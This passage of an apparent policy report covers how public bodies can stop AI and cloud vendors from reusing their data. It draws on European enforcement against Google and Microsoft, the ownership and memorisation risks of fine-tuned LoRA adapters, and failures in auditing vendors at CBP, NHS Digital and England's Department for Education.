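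In a separate reply published the same day, the regulator addressed processor agreements that reserve a right to send data outside the EU in special cases. A public body that leaves such open-ended wording in place may count as having accepted the transfers, and could even face criminal liability. It should ask the vendor whether the wording is meant as an instruction and, if it isn't, forbid the transfers in writing or get the wording removed. The reply covers only transfers, but the same steps would work for a clause that lets a vendor "improve its services".

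### The European Commission and Microsoft 365

The European Commission, a much larger customer than any Danish municipality, also signed a contract that did not meet legal requirements. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, began investigating the Commission's use of Microsoft 365 in May 2021, according to its *European Commission's use of M365 infringes data protection rules for EU institutions* (2024). On 8 March 2024 the EDPS found that the Commission had broken the EU institutions' version of the GDPR, and ordered it to stop unlawful data flows and bring its contract into compliance by 9 December 2024.

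The Commission reported three days before the deadline. It and Microsoft were both challenging the decision in court at the time, as Digital Watch's *EU reviews Microsoft 365 data compliance* noted, but they still negotiated changes. The EDPS closed the case on 11 July 2025, 16 months after its decision.

The closing letter, from Wiewiórowski (2025), in *Closure of enforcement proceedings in the Commission's use of Microsoft 365*, describes the changes. On reuse, the important ones were these:

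- The Commission specified which types of personal data Microsoft handles and for which purposes, and took measures to keep this true if Microsoft changes how the services work.
- All the Microsoft 365 services that the Commission uses are to come under the stricter of the data protection terms in the contract.
- The Commission gave binding, documented instructions to Microsoft, its affiliates and its sub-processors.
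- The amended contract names the countries outside Europe to which data may go, and the Commission and Microsoft documented that transfers to countries without adequate protection had been few and occasional.

Wiewiórowski concluded that Microsoft now processes the data only to provide the services to the Commission. Any further processing must serve a compatible purpose in the public interest and, within Europe, be required by EU or national law. This rules out product improvement much more firmly than a list of banned uses would, because any purpose not on the permitted list is forbidden.

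Bringing every service under one set of terms matters just as much. The Danish municipalities had a processor agreement for Workspace but not for the browser pupils used to open it. An agency that buys a fine-tuning service should check that its strictest terms also cover the monitoring tools, the support portal and any assistant the vendor adds later.

The EDPS based its conclusion on documents that the Commission submitted, and the letter refers to measures "implemented or scheduled", so some were not yet in place. The letter is good evidence of what the contract now requires, but weaker evidence of what happens inside Microsoft's systems.

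### The Dutch vendor managers

The Dutch central government negotiates with Microsoft, Google Cloud and AWS through one office in the justice ministry, SLM Rijk. The office commissions impact assessments of the products from outside specialists, mainly the consultancy Privacy Company. Each assessment rates the risks to the people whose data the product handles and gives the vendor a list of problems to fix. Under the GDPR, an organisation that can't reduce a high risk must consult the regulator before it starts processing, so a published list of high risks makes it hard for any ministry, school or university to keep buying the product without addressing them.

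Privacy Company had assessed Google Workspace for Education for two universities, and SURF and SIVON, the purchasing cooperatives for Dutch education, had asked the Dutch regulator for advice. In 2021, after what Privacy Company's *Google mitigates 8 high privacy risks for Workspace for Education* (2021) calls intense negotiations, Google agreed to changes, which averted possible enforcement. The updated assessment, *Update DPIA report Google Workspace for Education* (Nas and Terra, 2021), dates the outcome to 8 July and begins its account with Google's role as a processor. The same month, SLM Rijk negotiated an improved agreement for the government's version, with amended data processing terms.

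The office then had Privacy Company retest the government product to check whether Google had done what it promised. *Updated verification report Google Workspace Enterprise* (Privacy Company, May 2024) showed that all nine high risks from 2021 had gone or fallen to low. But the researchers also found five new processing operations that could lead to high risks (Nas and Terra, 2024, *New findings verification review Google Workspace Enterprise*). The software had changed in the nearly three years since the agreement, and an agency that relies on its original assessment would miss such changes.

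The Dutch work also changed the products other customers could buy. Google announced a processor mode for managed ChromeOS devices, first in the Netherlands and later in other markets. According to material KL submitted in June 2023, Google was still the controller for ChromeOS in Danish schools, so schools in two EU countries were using the same operating system on different terms.

The office has used the same method on generative AI. SLM Rijk's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), a memo dated 18 December, announced the office's assessment of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in Microsoft's office software. The parallel assessment for education had found four high risks. In a letter to the Dutch government, Microsoft committed to a series of steps by 4 April 2025 and proposed regular meetings. When the government asked for specific data on how accurately Copilot handles personal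 data, Microsoft offered "insights" into its practices and further talks about the level of detail.

By September 2025 the four high risks had been reduced to two medium ones, and there were also nine low risks, according to Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025). One of the medium risks was that Microsoft kept pseudonymised usage data for 18 months, which the assessors considered excessive. A vendor can learn from such data without training on anyone's documents. In December 2024 SURF had advised institutions not to use Copilot for the time being. It now accepted limited use, but urged restraint and told institutions to take many precautions themselves, including blocking Copilot's access to Bing.

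Kimmijser (2026), writing for Microsoft in *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed*, reported that a further reassessment had left the advice unchanged and that responsible use remained possible. It is unclear whether Microsoft has shortened the 18 months. About a year and a half of pressure from one country's public sector had moved the advice from "not yet" to limited use, but not to full approval.

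### What made the vendors move

A regulator's deadline had the clearest effect. Google made its concession to the Danish schools between an order in January and a cutoff in August, just before the new school year. Microsoft changed its contract with the Commission while it was still fighting the decision in court. In both cases the regulator threatened the customer rather than ordering the vendor to act, and the vendor had to choose between changing its terms and losing existing business.

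This pressure is hard on the buyer. EDPB's *Icelandic SA* reports that Iceland's regulator fined the municipality of Reykjanesbær €16,590 over its use of Google Workspace in schools, after an investigation that grew out of a Europe-wide review of cloud services in the public sector. The municipality was fined for terms it had little chance of rewriting. As in the Royal Free case, the regulator penalised the public body because it was the controller.

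Pooled demand worked by giving the vendor a single negotiator who could say what all the customers would do. KL spoke for dozens of municipalities, and SLM Rijk for a whole government. Pooling also spread the cost of the technical work. It did not replace regulators. KL had represented the municipalities for months before the January 2024 order, but Google had given up only part of what the regulator later required. In the Netherlands, the 2021 education talks took place under the prospect of enforcement.

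None of the three buyers convincingly threatened to leave on its own. The Danish schools wanted their Chromebooks back after the summer, and KL first asked for a law that would let the sharing continue. An order that might switch the products off gave the municipalities a threat they would probably never have made themselves. This is a reason for buyers to avoid depending on one product before they negotiate, because a vendor can see that 53 municipalities with classrooms full of its laptops are unlikely to leave.

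Publishing the Dutch assessments helped mostly by giving other buyers information they could use. The assessments list and rate the risks, and a school in another country can read them before it signs a contract. The research brief *Enforcement action improves privacy for children in education* (Hooper, Atabey and Pothong, 2024) attributes improvements in Google's policies and practices for schools to enforcement that grew out of the Dutch work.

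### What one municipality can do alone

Hooper and colleagues also found that individual schools remained in a weak position despite the gains. They still struggle with complex, opaque data practices and policies, and they still carry the burden of compliance. Denmark's experience was similar. Helsingør's case lasted about five years, and the municipality got its answer from Google only after KL and 52 others had joined in. The regulator warned that the contracts and products were so complex that a municipality could overlook the effects of a small change. It told municipalities either to get Google to simplify the agreements or to make sure they had the technical and legal expertise to understand them.

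Small buyers get only some of the benefits that a large buyer negotiates. PrivacyWeb's *Memo stand van zaken Microsoft*, a Dutch memo, states that the technical changes agreed with Microsoft became available to enterprise customers worldwide, but that the additional agreements on the duties of controller and processor did not. A town outside the Dutch government could therefore get the new privacy settings, which are useful but which a vendor can change in the next release, without the binding promise on how Microsoft would use its data or the audit rights that came with it.

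Towns that buy AI should try to join other buyers before they hire a lawyer. An existing national or regional agreement is the cheapest way to get terms that others have already negotiated. Where none exists, towns using the same product can split the cost of a joint assessment, which Datatilsynet encouraged municipalities to do. American cities generally have no data protection regulator that will set their vendors a deadline, so they depend even more on buying jointly or refusing to sign.

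A town that has to negotiate alone can still ask the vendor a few pointed questions before it buys:

- For which data does the vendor call itself a controller, and which document says so?
- Does any part of the product run on terms that the vendor makes with individual users?
- Has the vendor given another public customer a version in which it acts only as a processor, and will it offer the same one here?
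- Which settings must the town change to make the promise true, and who will check them after each update?

The vendor's answers belong in the contract. If the vendor won't answer the first question, the town can't tell what it is agreeing to share, and under the Danish ruling that alone would make the purchase unlawful.

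## Who owns and who holds the adapted model

A vendor that has given up every right to reuse claimants' letters can still have a model trained on them when the contract ends. Contracts often address this with one sentence about ownership, which can leave an agency owning a model it has no copy of, or with a copy it cannot run.

### Title, possession, licence and the ability to run the model

Title is legal ownership, which for a model mostly means the right to decide who may use it. Title to weights is less secure than title to a building because courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, which are set by software rather than written by a person. The agency's title therefore depends mainly on its contract, which binds the vendor and any subcontractor that accepted the same terms, but probably not an outsider who obtains the file.

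Possession means having the files. Perceptics had the travellers' photographs on its server without any right to them, and an AI vendor could likewise have an agency's adapter without any right to it.

A licence is permission to use something that belongs to someone else, and the owner can limit it by time, purpose or place. Customers of Microsoft's fine-tuning service have a strong licence to use their tuned models but do not possess them, because they cannot download them.

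To run the adapted model without the vendor, an agency needs the base model's weights, working software, suitable chips and people who understand all three. Without these, it may be unable to use an adapter after the vendor leaves, even if it owns the adapter and has a copy.

An agency that mainly fears vendor reuse should care most about who holds copies of the model. If it fears an interruption in service, it needs to be able to run the model without the vendor. Legal ownership is useful mostly later, when the agency wants to sue over misuse or give the model to a new contractor.

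### An adapter is small enough to email

The size of an adapter explains why possession is so hard to control. For example, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta that anyone can download, has 32 layers. Developers often adapt two grids of weights in each layer, the query and value projections, which help the model work out which earlier words matter to the next one. The query grid has 4,096 by 4,096 weights and the value grid has 4,096 by 1,024.

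At rank 16, LoRA's two thin grids for each full grid hold 16 × (rows + columns) numbers between them:

- query: 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072
- value: 16 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 81,920
- one layer: 212,992
- all 32 layers: 6,815,744

At two bytes (16 bits) per number, the adapter takes up about 14 MB. The full model, with 8 billion numbers, takes up about 16 GB, nearly 1,200 times as much. Adapting all seven main grids in each layer produces an adapter of about 42 million numbers, or 84 MB, which is still smaller than many slide decks.

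A network monitor might detect someone copying 16 GB out of a government account, but it is much less likely to detect 14 MB, which fits in an email attachment.

An adapter works only with its base model, so a stolen adapter is most useful when the base model is open and the thief can download it for free. If the base model is closed, only its developer and the developer's cloud partners have it. The vendor can then use its copy of the adapter, but the agency can't use its own copy without the vendor.

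Full fine-tuning changes all the weights and produces a 16 GB file that combines the base model with the changes. Anyone who has both the original and the tuned version can recover the changes by subtracting one from the other. But a developer that keeps its base model secret can't hand over a fully tuned version without giving away something very close to the base model. It could deliver a LoRA adapter with much less risk, because the adapter contains only the changes.

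### How much of the letters the weights retain

Agencies should protect this small file as they protect the records, because it may contain some of them. Researchers disagree about how much.

*Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on models from the GPT-2 and Llama 3 families. The LoRA models performed their tasks well and showed almost no memorisation on a test for text copied from the training data. However, *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) cites experiments in which fine-tuned models leaked personal details at higher rates than their base models.

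A model fine-tuned with LoRA can leak less training data than a fully fine-tuned model but more than one that was not fine-tuned. Leakage tests also measure different things. A test for copied passages could miss a leaked phone number because it is short, even though the leak does far more harm than a repeated sentence of small talk.

*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (January 2026) counted leaked personal details directly. Part of the study compared two adapters for the smallest Llama 3.2 model, which has about a billion weights. One adapter had rank 8 and 5.6 million weights, and the other had rank 64 and 45.1 million.

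| Extraction method | Rank 8: total details (distinct) | Rank 64: total details (distinct) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the model's likeliest continuation | 40 (17) | 40 (23) |
| Sample many continuations | 849 (165) | 849 (199) |

The totals match exactly in both rows, which is odd, so the distinct counts are probably the better guide. An adapter eight times larger leaked 20% to 35% more distinct details, so most of the leakage was already present in the smaller one. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern, in which memorisation rose with rank and then levelled off. An agency therefore can't make an adapter safe just by making it smaller.

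Sampling produced about 21 times as many details as taking the most likely answer, and an attacker who has the model file can sample for as long as they like.

Redacting the letters before training reduces the danger but does not remove it. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs* cites attacks that use the surrounding text to reconstruct redacted details with high accuracy. Removing duplicates also helps, because models memorise repeated text more readily. This matters for a benefits agency because people in trouble write repeatedly, and each letter may contain the same phone number and account of what went wrong.

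An agency could measure this effect on its own training file. *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) describes a suitable test, which uses emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company. The researchers repeated messages containing phone numbers a varying number of times in the training file and fine-tuned two small open-weight models with LoRA. They then prompted each model with the text preceding a number and counted a success only if the model reproduced every digit. A contractor could run the same test with invented claimants, and the agency would learn how many times a record can be repeated before its model starts to reproduce it.

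### What happened in models of health records

Foresight is an NHS model that learned from coded medical events. Researchers have tested smaller models of the same general kind using MIMIC-IV, a public collection of de-identified American hospital records. Memorisation is harder to detect in coded records than in letters, because a good medical model should be able to guess a diagnosis for a patient it has never seen.

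*An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model could predict a sensitive condition from part of a patient's record, with the codes directly related to that condition removed. Given only facts such as age and sex, the model did little better than chance and flagged nobody. Given the first 50 codes of each record, it flagged 202 patients as having a mental health condition. It was correct for 72% of them, but it missed nearly nine in ten of the patients who had such a condition.

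Some of these predictions were medically sound. The model predicted HIV for a patient with a very low count of one type of immune cell, as a doctor might. But it also predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its continuations for a 48-year-old whose prompt included little except a history of falls and a short emergency visit. The researchers marked cases like this for further investigation, since the model might have learned a crude association or memorized the patient's data.

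To test whether a model had memorised individual patients, Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, trained one with 49.5 million weights on the records of 228,508 patients and compared its behaviour on those patients and on patients it had never seen. If it does equally well on both groups, it has learned general medical patterns rather than details about particular patients.

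In one test, Stibbe and colleagues gave the model up to 400 steps of a patient's history and had it predict the next 100. Its predictions were only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points more accurate for patients in its training data than for unseen patients. In another test, they took 300 training patients and 300 unseen patients, all diagnosed with depression, and prompted the model with just enough of each history to identify the patient uniquely. At the model's best stage of training, depression appeared in 16.4% of its continuations for the training patients and 16.8% for the unseen ones. They warn that this does not rule out memorisation, because the prompts were short and a diagnosis may come much later in a record than the model's continuation reached.

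Their most sensitive test added a random label, A or B, to the end of each patient's record. Medical knowledge can't help a model guess a random label, so any result better than chance must come from memory. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.549 on training patients and 0.500 on unseen ones. It had retained something about the training patients as a group, but hardly enough to expose a particular person.

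Then they trained the same kind of model on data from only 1,000 patients and deliberately trained it for too long. It memorised virtually every label, so it scored 1.000 on those patients but stayed at chance on the rest.

A file of a few thousand labelled letters is much closer in size to the second experiment's dataset than to the first's. The comparison isn't exact, because an agency starts from a model already trained on the language, and a competent contractor stops training when errors on unseen letters stop falling. Even so, an agency whose file covers one office shouldn't rely on a good result from a national dataset. It should ask the contractor for the error on training letters and on unseen letters at each stage, and treat a widening gap between them as a reason to discard the model.

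### When a model counts as personal data

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopted Opinion 28/2024, on data protection in AI models, on 17 December 2024, according to CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. The board said regulators should decide case by case whether a model is anonymous, rather than assume that models trained on personal data always are, as the lawyer Varytimidou explains in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*.

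IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* summarises the two parts of the test. The controller must show with evidence that there is only an "insignificant" likelihood that anyone could extract personal data from the model, or that its answers relate to the people in the training data. A vendor's general assurance that models don't store documents would not meet that standard. Hamburg's data protection authority had argued a few months earlier that storing a language model does not amount to storing personal data, but the board's opinion now guides regulators across the EU.

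If the agency's adapter fails the test, anyone with a copy holds citizens' personal data. A vendor then needs a legal basis to keep the adapter, and sending it to a data centre abroad is a transfer of personal data.

If the adapter passes the anonymity test, data protection law no longer limits what the vendor does with it. The skill at sorting letters that the model learned from officials' labels is not personal data either. Proving the model anonymous therefore protects claimants but removes one of the agency's legal controls over the vendor, so the agency needs a contract term that forbids reuse whatever the test result. Stibbe and colleagues' weak but measurable result, a score of 0.549, shows how uncertain the outcome can be, and it is unclear how a regulator would treat it.

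### GSA's ownership terms

In March 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA) drafted a clause on vendors' use of government data that also gave the government full ownership of "custom developments", meaning anything a vendor designs, modifies, configures or improves specifically for the government under the contract. The definition expressly included changes to a model that result from training or fine-tuning. Vendors kept their AI systems and base models, along with anything they had made before the contract or developed independently without using the government's confidential information.

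Under that draft, a vendor had to reserve a custom model for the government's exclusive use, keep it confidential and not use it to benefit anyone but the government without written permission. Any rights the vendor acquired in improvements to government data passed to the government as soon as they arose. In *AI for GSA Contractors*, the law firm Jenner & Block described these ownership rights as broad and immediate.

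The March terms were also less complete than they look. Suppose the benefits agency had used them to buy an adapter for a closed model.

| Question | Answer under the March draft |
|---|---|
| Who has title to the adapter? | The government |
| Who possesses it? | The vendor, which could store and copy it for contract work. The required export tools covered data, documents and chat histories, and did not mention weights |
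| Who may use it? | The vendor for the contract only. The government had a licence to the whole AI system that the vendor could not revoke, but it expired with the contract |
| Can the agency run it alone? | No. The base model stayed with the vendor |

The draft also required open, standard formats for custom developments, which would help an agency that had a copy. It let the agency and the vendor revise the ownership terms by agreement in each order, so an official could accept a discount or an earlier start in exchange for giving up title that GSA's lawyers had secured.

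*Navigating the GSA's Proposed AI Procurement Clause*, by the contractors' lawyers Ward & Berry, called the government's ownership of custom developments alarming because the clause defined them so broadly. The objection was reasonable, since "configurations" and "workflows" could include a general-purpose tool that a vendor happened to improve during a government project.

The June draft gave the vendors some of what they wanted. Crowell & Moring noted that GSA had dropped the licence to use a contractor's system for any lawful government purpose. PSC welcomed the protection of contractors' intellectual property but asked GSA to narrow the ownership terms further. The draft kept government ownership of custom developments, according to a summary by the procurement news service PubKGroup and the analysis by Letson and colleagues.

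The draft exempts trade secrets from its documentation duties, and a closed model's weights are an obvious trade secret. The exemption doesn't change who owns an adapter, but a vendor could cite it when an agency asks to inspect or collect what it owns. Whether the agency succeeds can depend on the training method, which officials usually leave to the engineers. If the vendor used LoRA, the agency could answer that the adapter is a separate file that the government owns, so the vendor can't claim it as its own secret. If the vendor tuned all the weights, it could reasonably reply that handing them over would disclose its base model.

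Will's report on the final clause mentions no change to government ownership of custom developments, so the government probably still owns them, but an official should confirm this in the text of the clause before relying on it. Vendors did gain in one respect. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* reports that the final clause defines "background data", which stays with the vendor, more broadly than the draft did.

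A vendor might bring a letter-sorting adapter it built for an insurer and train it further on claimants' letters. The vendor would own the starting adapter and the government would own the changes, but both would be in one file. Before training begins on any government records, the agency should have the vendor deposit a copy of its starting weights, or at least a digital fingerprint of them, so there is a record of where the vendor started. Better still, the agency should require the vendor to start with a new adapter.

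### What two hospitals got for their records

Two older health partnerships show what institutions accepted before standard terms existed. In both, companies built new models from hospital records, which gives a company a stronger claim to the model than fine-tuning one for a paying customer does.

Moorfields Eye Hospital, an NHS trust in London, began working with DeepMind in 2016 and gave it access to about a million anonymised eye scans. In 2018 they published results for a system that recommended the right referral for more than 50 eye conditions in 94% of cases, about as often as leading specialists. DeepMind kept the technology, but under terms it announced that August, Moorfields could use any resulting product free of charge at all 30 of its UK sites for an initial five years, provided the product passed clinical trials. The hospital also owned the database that DeepMind had cleaned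 and labelled, and its researchers were already using it for nine other studies.

The University of Chicago's medical centre, which is private, made its agreement with Google in December 2016. It sent Google de-identified records of adult patients from 2010 to mid-2016, including dates of treatment and doctors' free-text notes. Google used them to develop models that predict events such as hospital readmission. In return, according to the federal trial court, the university received a perpetual licence to use the trained models and their predictions, but only for its own non-commercial research. Google promised not to try to identify any patient.

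Matt Dinerstein, a former patient, sued both institutions in 2019. In *Dinerstein v Google*, the trial judge accepted in 2020 that the licence could count as payment for the records, but dismissed his claims. The appeals court upheld the dismissal in July 2023 because he had not shown that Google had identified him or that he had suffered a concrete injury. As with Prismall's claim in England, patients had little legal recourse once the hospital had signed the agreement.

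| | Moorfields and DeepMind | Chicago and Google |
|---|---|---|
| Title to the model | DeepMind | Google |
| What the hospital could do with the result | Treat patients, free for five years, if a product passed trials | Internal non-commercial research, with no end date |
| What else it received | Ownership of the cleaned and labelled database | Nothing comparable in the licence |

Moorfields got the better deal. Its right to use the model depended on a product that might never arrive, but it could use the labelled database immediately, including to train another model with another partner. Chicago's licence is perpetual but doesn't cover running a ward. The Moorfields deal suggests that an agency's labelled data may be worth more than the model. Base models go out of date quickly, and whoever has the letters and the officials' labels can train a new adapter for the next one in hours or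 days.

### What to ask for, and what vendors will answer

An agency gives up little by asking for title to the adapted model. Title lets it forbid other uses, share the model with another department and hire a different firm to maintain it. Title matters even when the base model is open. Under Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, whoever modifies the model owns the modifications as far as Meta is concerned. If a contractor does the training, the contractor may be the owner, so the agency needs a written assignment to be sure it owns the modifications.

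Vendors object that they can't build good tools if each customer owns the improvements made for it, and that they will charge more to make up for the loss. To meet most of this objection, the agency should take title only to the labels, the test sets and the weights trained on its records. The vendor would keep its training code and general-purpose software, and license to the agency whatever the model needs.

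Custody, meaning that the agency holds the weights in storage it controls, protects claimants more directly. It lets the agency log every access and keep the model if the vendor goes bankrupt or loses interest. Closed-model developers will usually refuse, for the reason already given. They can also argue, often correctly, that a large cloud company guards files better than a small agency does. An agency without the staff to protect the weights could lose its only copy, so it should store them in an account run by a public body with better security.

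A vendor that runs the model has to have a copy, and it needs backups to recover from a failure, so an absolute ban on vendor copies will push vendors into promising something they can't deliver. The contract should instead name the systems that may contain the weights, give a reason for each copy and forbid all others, including copies on engineers' laptops. Vendors may complain that this slows repairs, but the delay is justified where the letters describe violence or illness, because every extra copy of the adapter is another place from which someone could extract those details.

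Requiring an open-weight base model gives an agency the best chance of running the system on its own. Any competent contractor can then host it, which brings in more bidders, and the adapter remains usable if the developer retires the model. Developers of closed models argue that the requirement excludes their more capable products and leaves the agency to handle updates and safety testing. Open-weight models are also subject to restrictions, such as the list of forbidden uses in Meta's licence and GSA's foreign-control terms. They add a security risk too, because a thief can run a stolen adapter on their own computer.

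The benefits agency's original letters already need to be kept in a secure data environment, so the strongest arrangement is to adapt an open-weight base model there. The agency then holds the adapted model from the start and doesn't have to ask a vendor to return it. If the agency needs a closed model instead, it should avoid fine-tuning on the original letters, because the vendor would hold the only working copy of what the model learned, even though the government would nominally own it.

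## Auditing the vendor

The benefits agency may now have a contract that forbids reuse, gives it ownership of the adapter and names every system that may hold a copy, but it has only the vendor's word that the vendor is complying. In an audit, someone independent of the vendor examines its systems and compares what happened to the data with what the contract allows. Published audits of fine-tuning contracts are hard to find, but governments have long shared sensitive records with outside organisations. Three such programmes, two in England and one in the United States, show how the checking fails.

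### Photographs at the border

When passengers board an international flight at many American airports, a camera takes their picture and sends it to CBP, the US border agency. CBP's software compares it with the photographs travellers supplied for passports and visas, and the airline sees only "match" or "no match". Under CBP's rules, the airline must delete the picture immediately after sending it and may not use it for its own business, and CBP may audit the airline.

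*Facial Recognition Technology*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that CBP had hardly used this power. Airlines had taken part since 2017, but CBP first audited a commercial partner in March 2020, after the system had checked more than 7 million travellers. By May, CBP had audited one of its more than 20 airline partners and had no plan for auditing the others. It had reissued its requirements for partners in January without audit procedures, which officials said would let them avoid revising the document whenever the procedures changed. They promised to send partners the procedures before each audit, but had not yet written them.

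Officials told GAO that audits had not been a priority because partners could not get into CBP's internal databases and had no incentive to keep the photographs. An airline with its own camera at the gate, however, doesn't need those databases to keep a copy. Airline representatives said their members did not want the liability, but privacy groups pointed out that an airline could use the photographs to admit passengers to its lounges by facial recognition.

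CBP had not audited its contractors before the Perceptics breach. Its security officials doubted that an audit would have exposed the weakness, because the rules already forbade contractors to take data away. A review of the rules alone would have missed it, but an auditor who plugged a USB drive into the computer at the site would have discovered that the files could be copied.

CBP then drew up an audit plan, and GAO closed its recommendation as implemented. The follow-up notes to GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020) list one assessment in fiscal year 2020, assessments at five locations in 2021 and four assessments in 2022, each with vulnerability tests on site. That is an improvement, but ten assessments in three years is slow for a system that covered 27 airports in May 2020. The assessments also concentrate on the cameras and their connections to CBP, so they might miss a copy of the photos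 that an airline had moved to another department. CBP will have more to audit, because a 2025 rule extends the photographing of foreign travellers. CBP expects to cover entry and exit at all airports and seaports within three to five years, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Photograph All Non-Americans Entering, Exiting Country*.

### Patient records in England

NHS Digital managed health data in England until NHS England absorbed it in 2023. It released patient records to drug companies, universities and local health bodies under data sharing agreements, and audited the recipients on a rolling basis. In May 2022 the medical journal *The BMJ* published an investigation of those audits by the reporter Esther Oxford.

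Hundreds of organisations breached their agreements on patient data over seven years, according to Medical Xpress' *Hundreds of patient data breaches are left unpunished, reveals The BMJ* (2022). The drug company GlaxoSmithKline and Imperial College London were among those with "high risk" breaches. In another high-risk case, local NHS commissioners let Virgin Care, a private provider, receive identifiable patient data without NHS Digital's permission. Auditors grade risk from low to critical, so some of the breaches were presumably minor.

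IET's *Hundreds of organisations failing to protect patient's high-risk data, says BMJ* reported that none of these organisations lost access to patient data. medConfidential had complained for years that no audited recipient faced a lasting sanction, and that in some cases NHS Digital published no record of follow-up. medConfidential cites Harvey Walsh, a health data company that had already breached its contract in September 2016. The next audit, published in April 2017, appeared to show at least four breaches of data protection law.

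NHS England can suspend access, require a recipient to destroy the data and report a breach to the ICO. But its *Data sharing audits* explains that it weighs any penalty against the possible harm to patient care. That risk is a good reason not to cut off a body that plans local hospital services, but a much weaker reason not to cut off a drug company.

Some of the audits were also thin. NHS Digital's *Data sharing remote audit* describes a routine audit of how the University of Manchester received, used, protected and destroyed the data. The auditors conducted the interviews by video and noted that they had limited sight of physical controls. Auditors can check a list of approved users over video, but they won't find an undisclosed copy of the data on a hard drive.

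When NHS Digital reviewed an earlier audit of Public Health England, it also stopped following up two unresolved findings. It recorded both as "Open, but not for follow-up" because the government had dissolved Public Health England in October 2021. The organisation's work passed to other bodies, and its data presumably did too.

### Learner records and online gambling

England's Department for Education runs the Learning Records Service, a database of the qualifications of people aged 14 and over, which colleges and training providers can search. A training provider called Edududes had access, and the department let a company called Trustopia keep that access after Trustopia said it was Edududes' new trading name. Trustopia was in fact a screening firm, and it used the database to check whether people opening online gambling accounts were 18, according to the ICO's *Department for Education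 warned after gambling companies benefit from learning records database* (2022).

Hunton's *The Information Commissioner’s Office Issues UK Department for Education with Formal Reprimand* reports that Trustopia had access to the database from September 2018 to January 2020 and made more than 20,000 searches, or over a thousand a month. Trustopia supplied the age checks to another company, GB Group, which served the gambling firms. Schools Week's *DfE reprimanded after pupil data used by gambling firms* reports that the Sunday Times exposed this in 2020. Trustopia could have looked up any of the 28 million people in the database, the figure many headlines used, but it searched for far fewer.

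In its reprimand of 2 November 2022, the ICO (2022) wrote that the department had allowed this use "without appropriate control or oversight". The department avoided a fine of more than £10 million. Simple checks would probably have exposed Trustopia much earlier. A training provider has students, so an official could have asked for a list and compared it with the searches.

### Having an audit right, using it and acting on the result

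| | Border photographs | Patient records | Learner records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power to check | Yes, in the partners' terms | Yes, through the sharing agreements | The department could grant or withdraw access |
| Checks made | One airline partner in about three years | Regular audits, with published results | None that caught the misuse |
| What followed | A plan and about four audits a year | No organisation lost access | A reprimand for the department |

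CBP barely used its right to audit, and NHS Digital carried out audits but rarely punished what it found. The education department gave a company access without finding out what sort of company it was. A contract can help with all of these failures if it sets dates and consequences, since vendors have little reason to fear an audit right with no date attached. For example, the vendor could agree to one audit before it receives any real letters and another six months after training starts, with more at short notice.

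Outsiders exposed the problem in every case: GAO at the border, the medical journal *The BMJ* in the health service and a newspaper at the education department. *The BMJ* could do so because NHS Digital published its audits. An agency should therefore publish its findings about a vendor, leaving out details that would help an attacker, and state whether each problem has been fixed.

The agency should also appoint the auditor itself and choose one with technical staff, because the solicitors' audit for the Royal Free left its main question in dispute.

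### Inspecting systems or asking for documents

Many contracts give the buyer only the right to request documents the vendor already has, which is weaker than an audit. GSA's AI clause leans this way because, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a contractor can show compliance with paperwork about its subcontractors.

The clause does let the government examine the model directly. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reports that agencies may run automated assessments of it for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend its use at any time. On request, contractors must also supply documentation and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" in federal policy. These powers concern how the model answers and would not help an agency find out who opened the training file. But "other factors" looks broad enough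 to cover a test for memorised letters, and an agency that wants to run one should say so in its order.

An older GSA clause also lets the agency's representatives examine a contractor's books, documents and records for up to three years after final payment (GSA, 2026). GSA's *Contract clause* (2026) limits this to larger contracts that meet certain conditions, such as advance payments or the use of government property. These conditions mostly concern money, and a contractor could argue that a server log is not a record of a transaction.

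If the agency wants to know whether old letters remain in the vendor's backups, a document request will get it the backup policy, but an inspection lets an auditor search the backup system for the letters. The contract should let the auditor use a read-only account on the relevant systems, copy logs, interview staff without their managers present and run tests. It should also require the vendor to keep logs, because the auditor can't check records that were never made.

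### What to inspect in a fine-tuning contract

The auditor should compare each of the vendor's records with something that the vendor did not write, or had other reasons to keep accurate.

| What to inspect | What the vendor should keep | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs | Who opened which file, when and for which task | The agency's own log of its encryption key |
| Training runs | A manifest of every run and its inputs | The bill for AI chips |
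| Copies and backups | A list of every place that holds letters, labels or weights | A search of the storage and a trial restore |
| Staff | Names, dates and the other products each person works on | Timesheets and the change history of the commercial product |
| Subcontractors | A list of firms and the terms each accepted | The vendor's payments to suppliers |

A manifest is a list with one entry for each training run. Each entry should give the date, the person who started the run, the base model, the files used, the weights produced and where those weights are now. For each file, it should also include a digital fingerprint, a short string that software computes from the file's contents and that changes if anyone alters even one character. The auditor recomputes the fingerprints to confirm that the training files are the ones the agency approved.

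Auditors can check the manifest against the bill for chip time. If the manifest lists 14 runs that used 310 hours and the bill shows 420, the vendor has to explain the other 110. The reason may be innocent, such as failed runs that nobody recorded. But failed runs matter too, because training software usually saves copies of the weights as it goes, and each copy has been trained on the letters. The vendor may have dozens of these copies from a project that officially produced one adapter.

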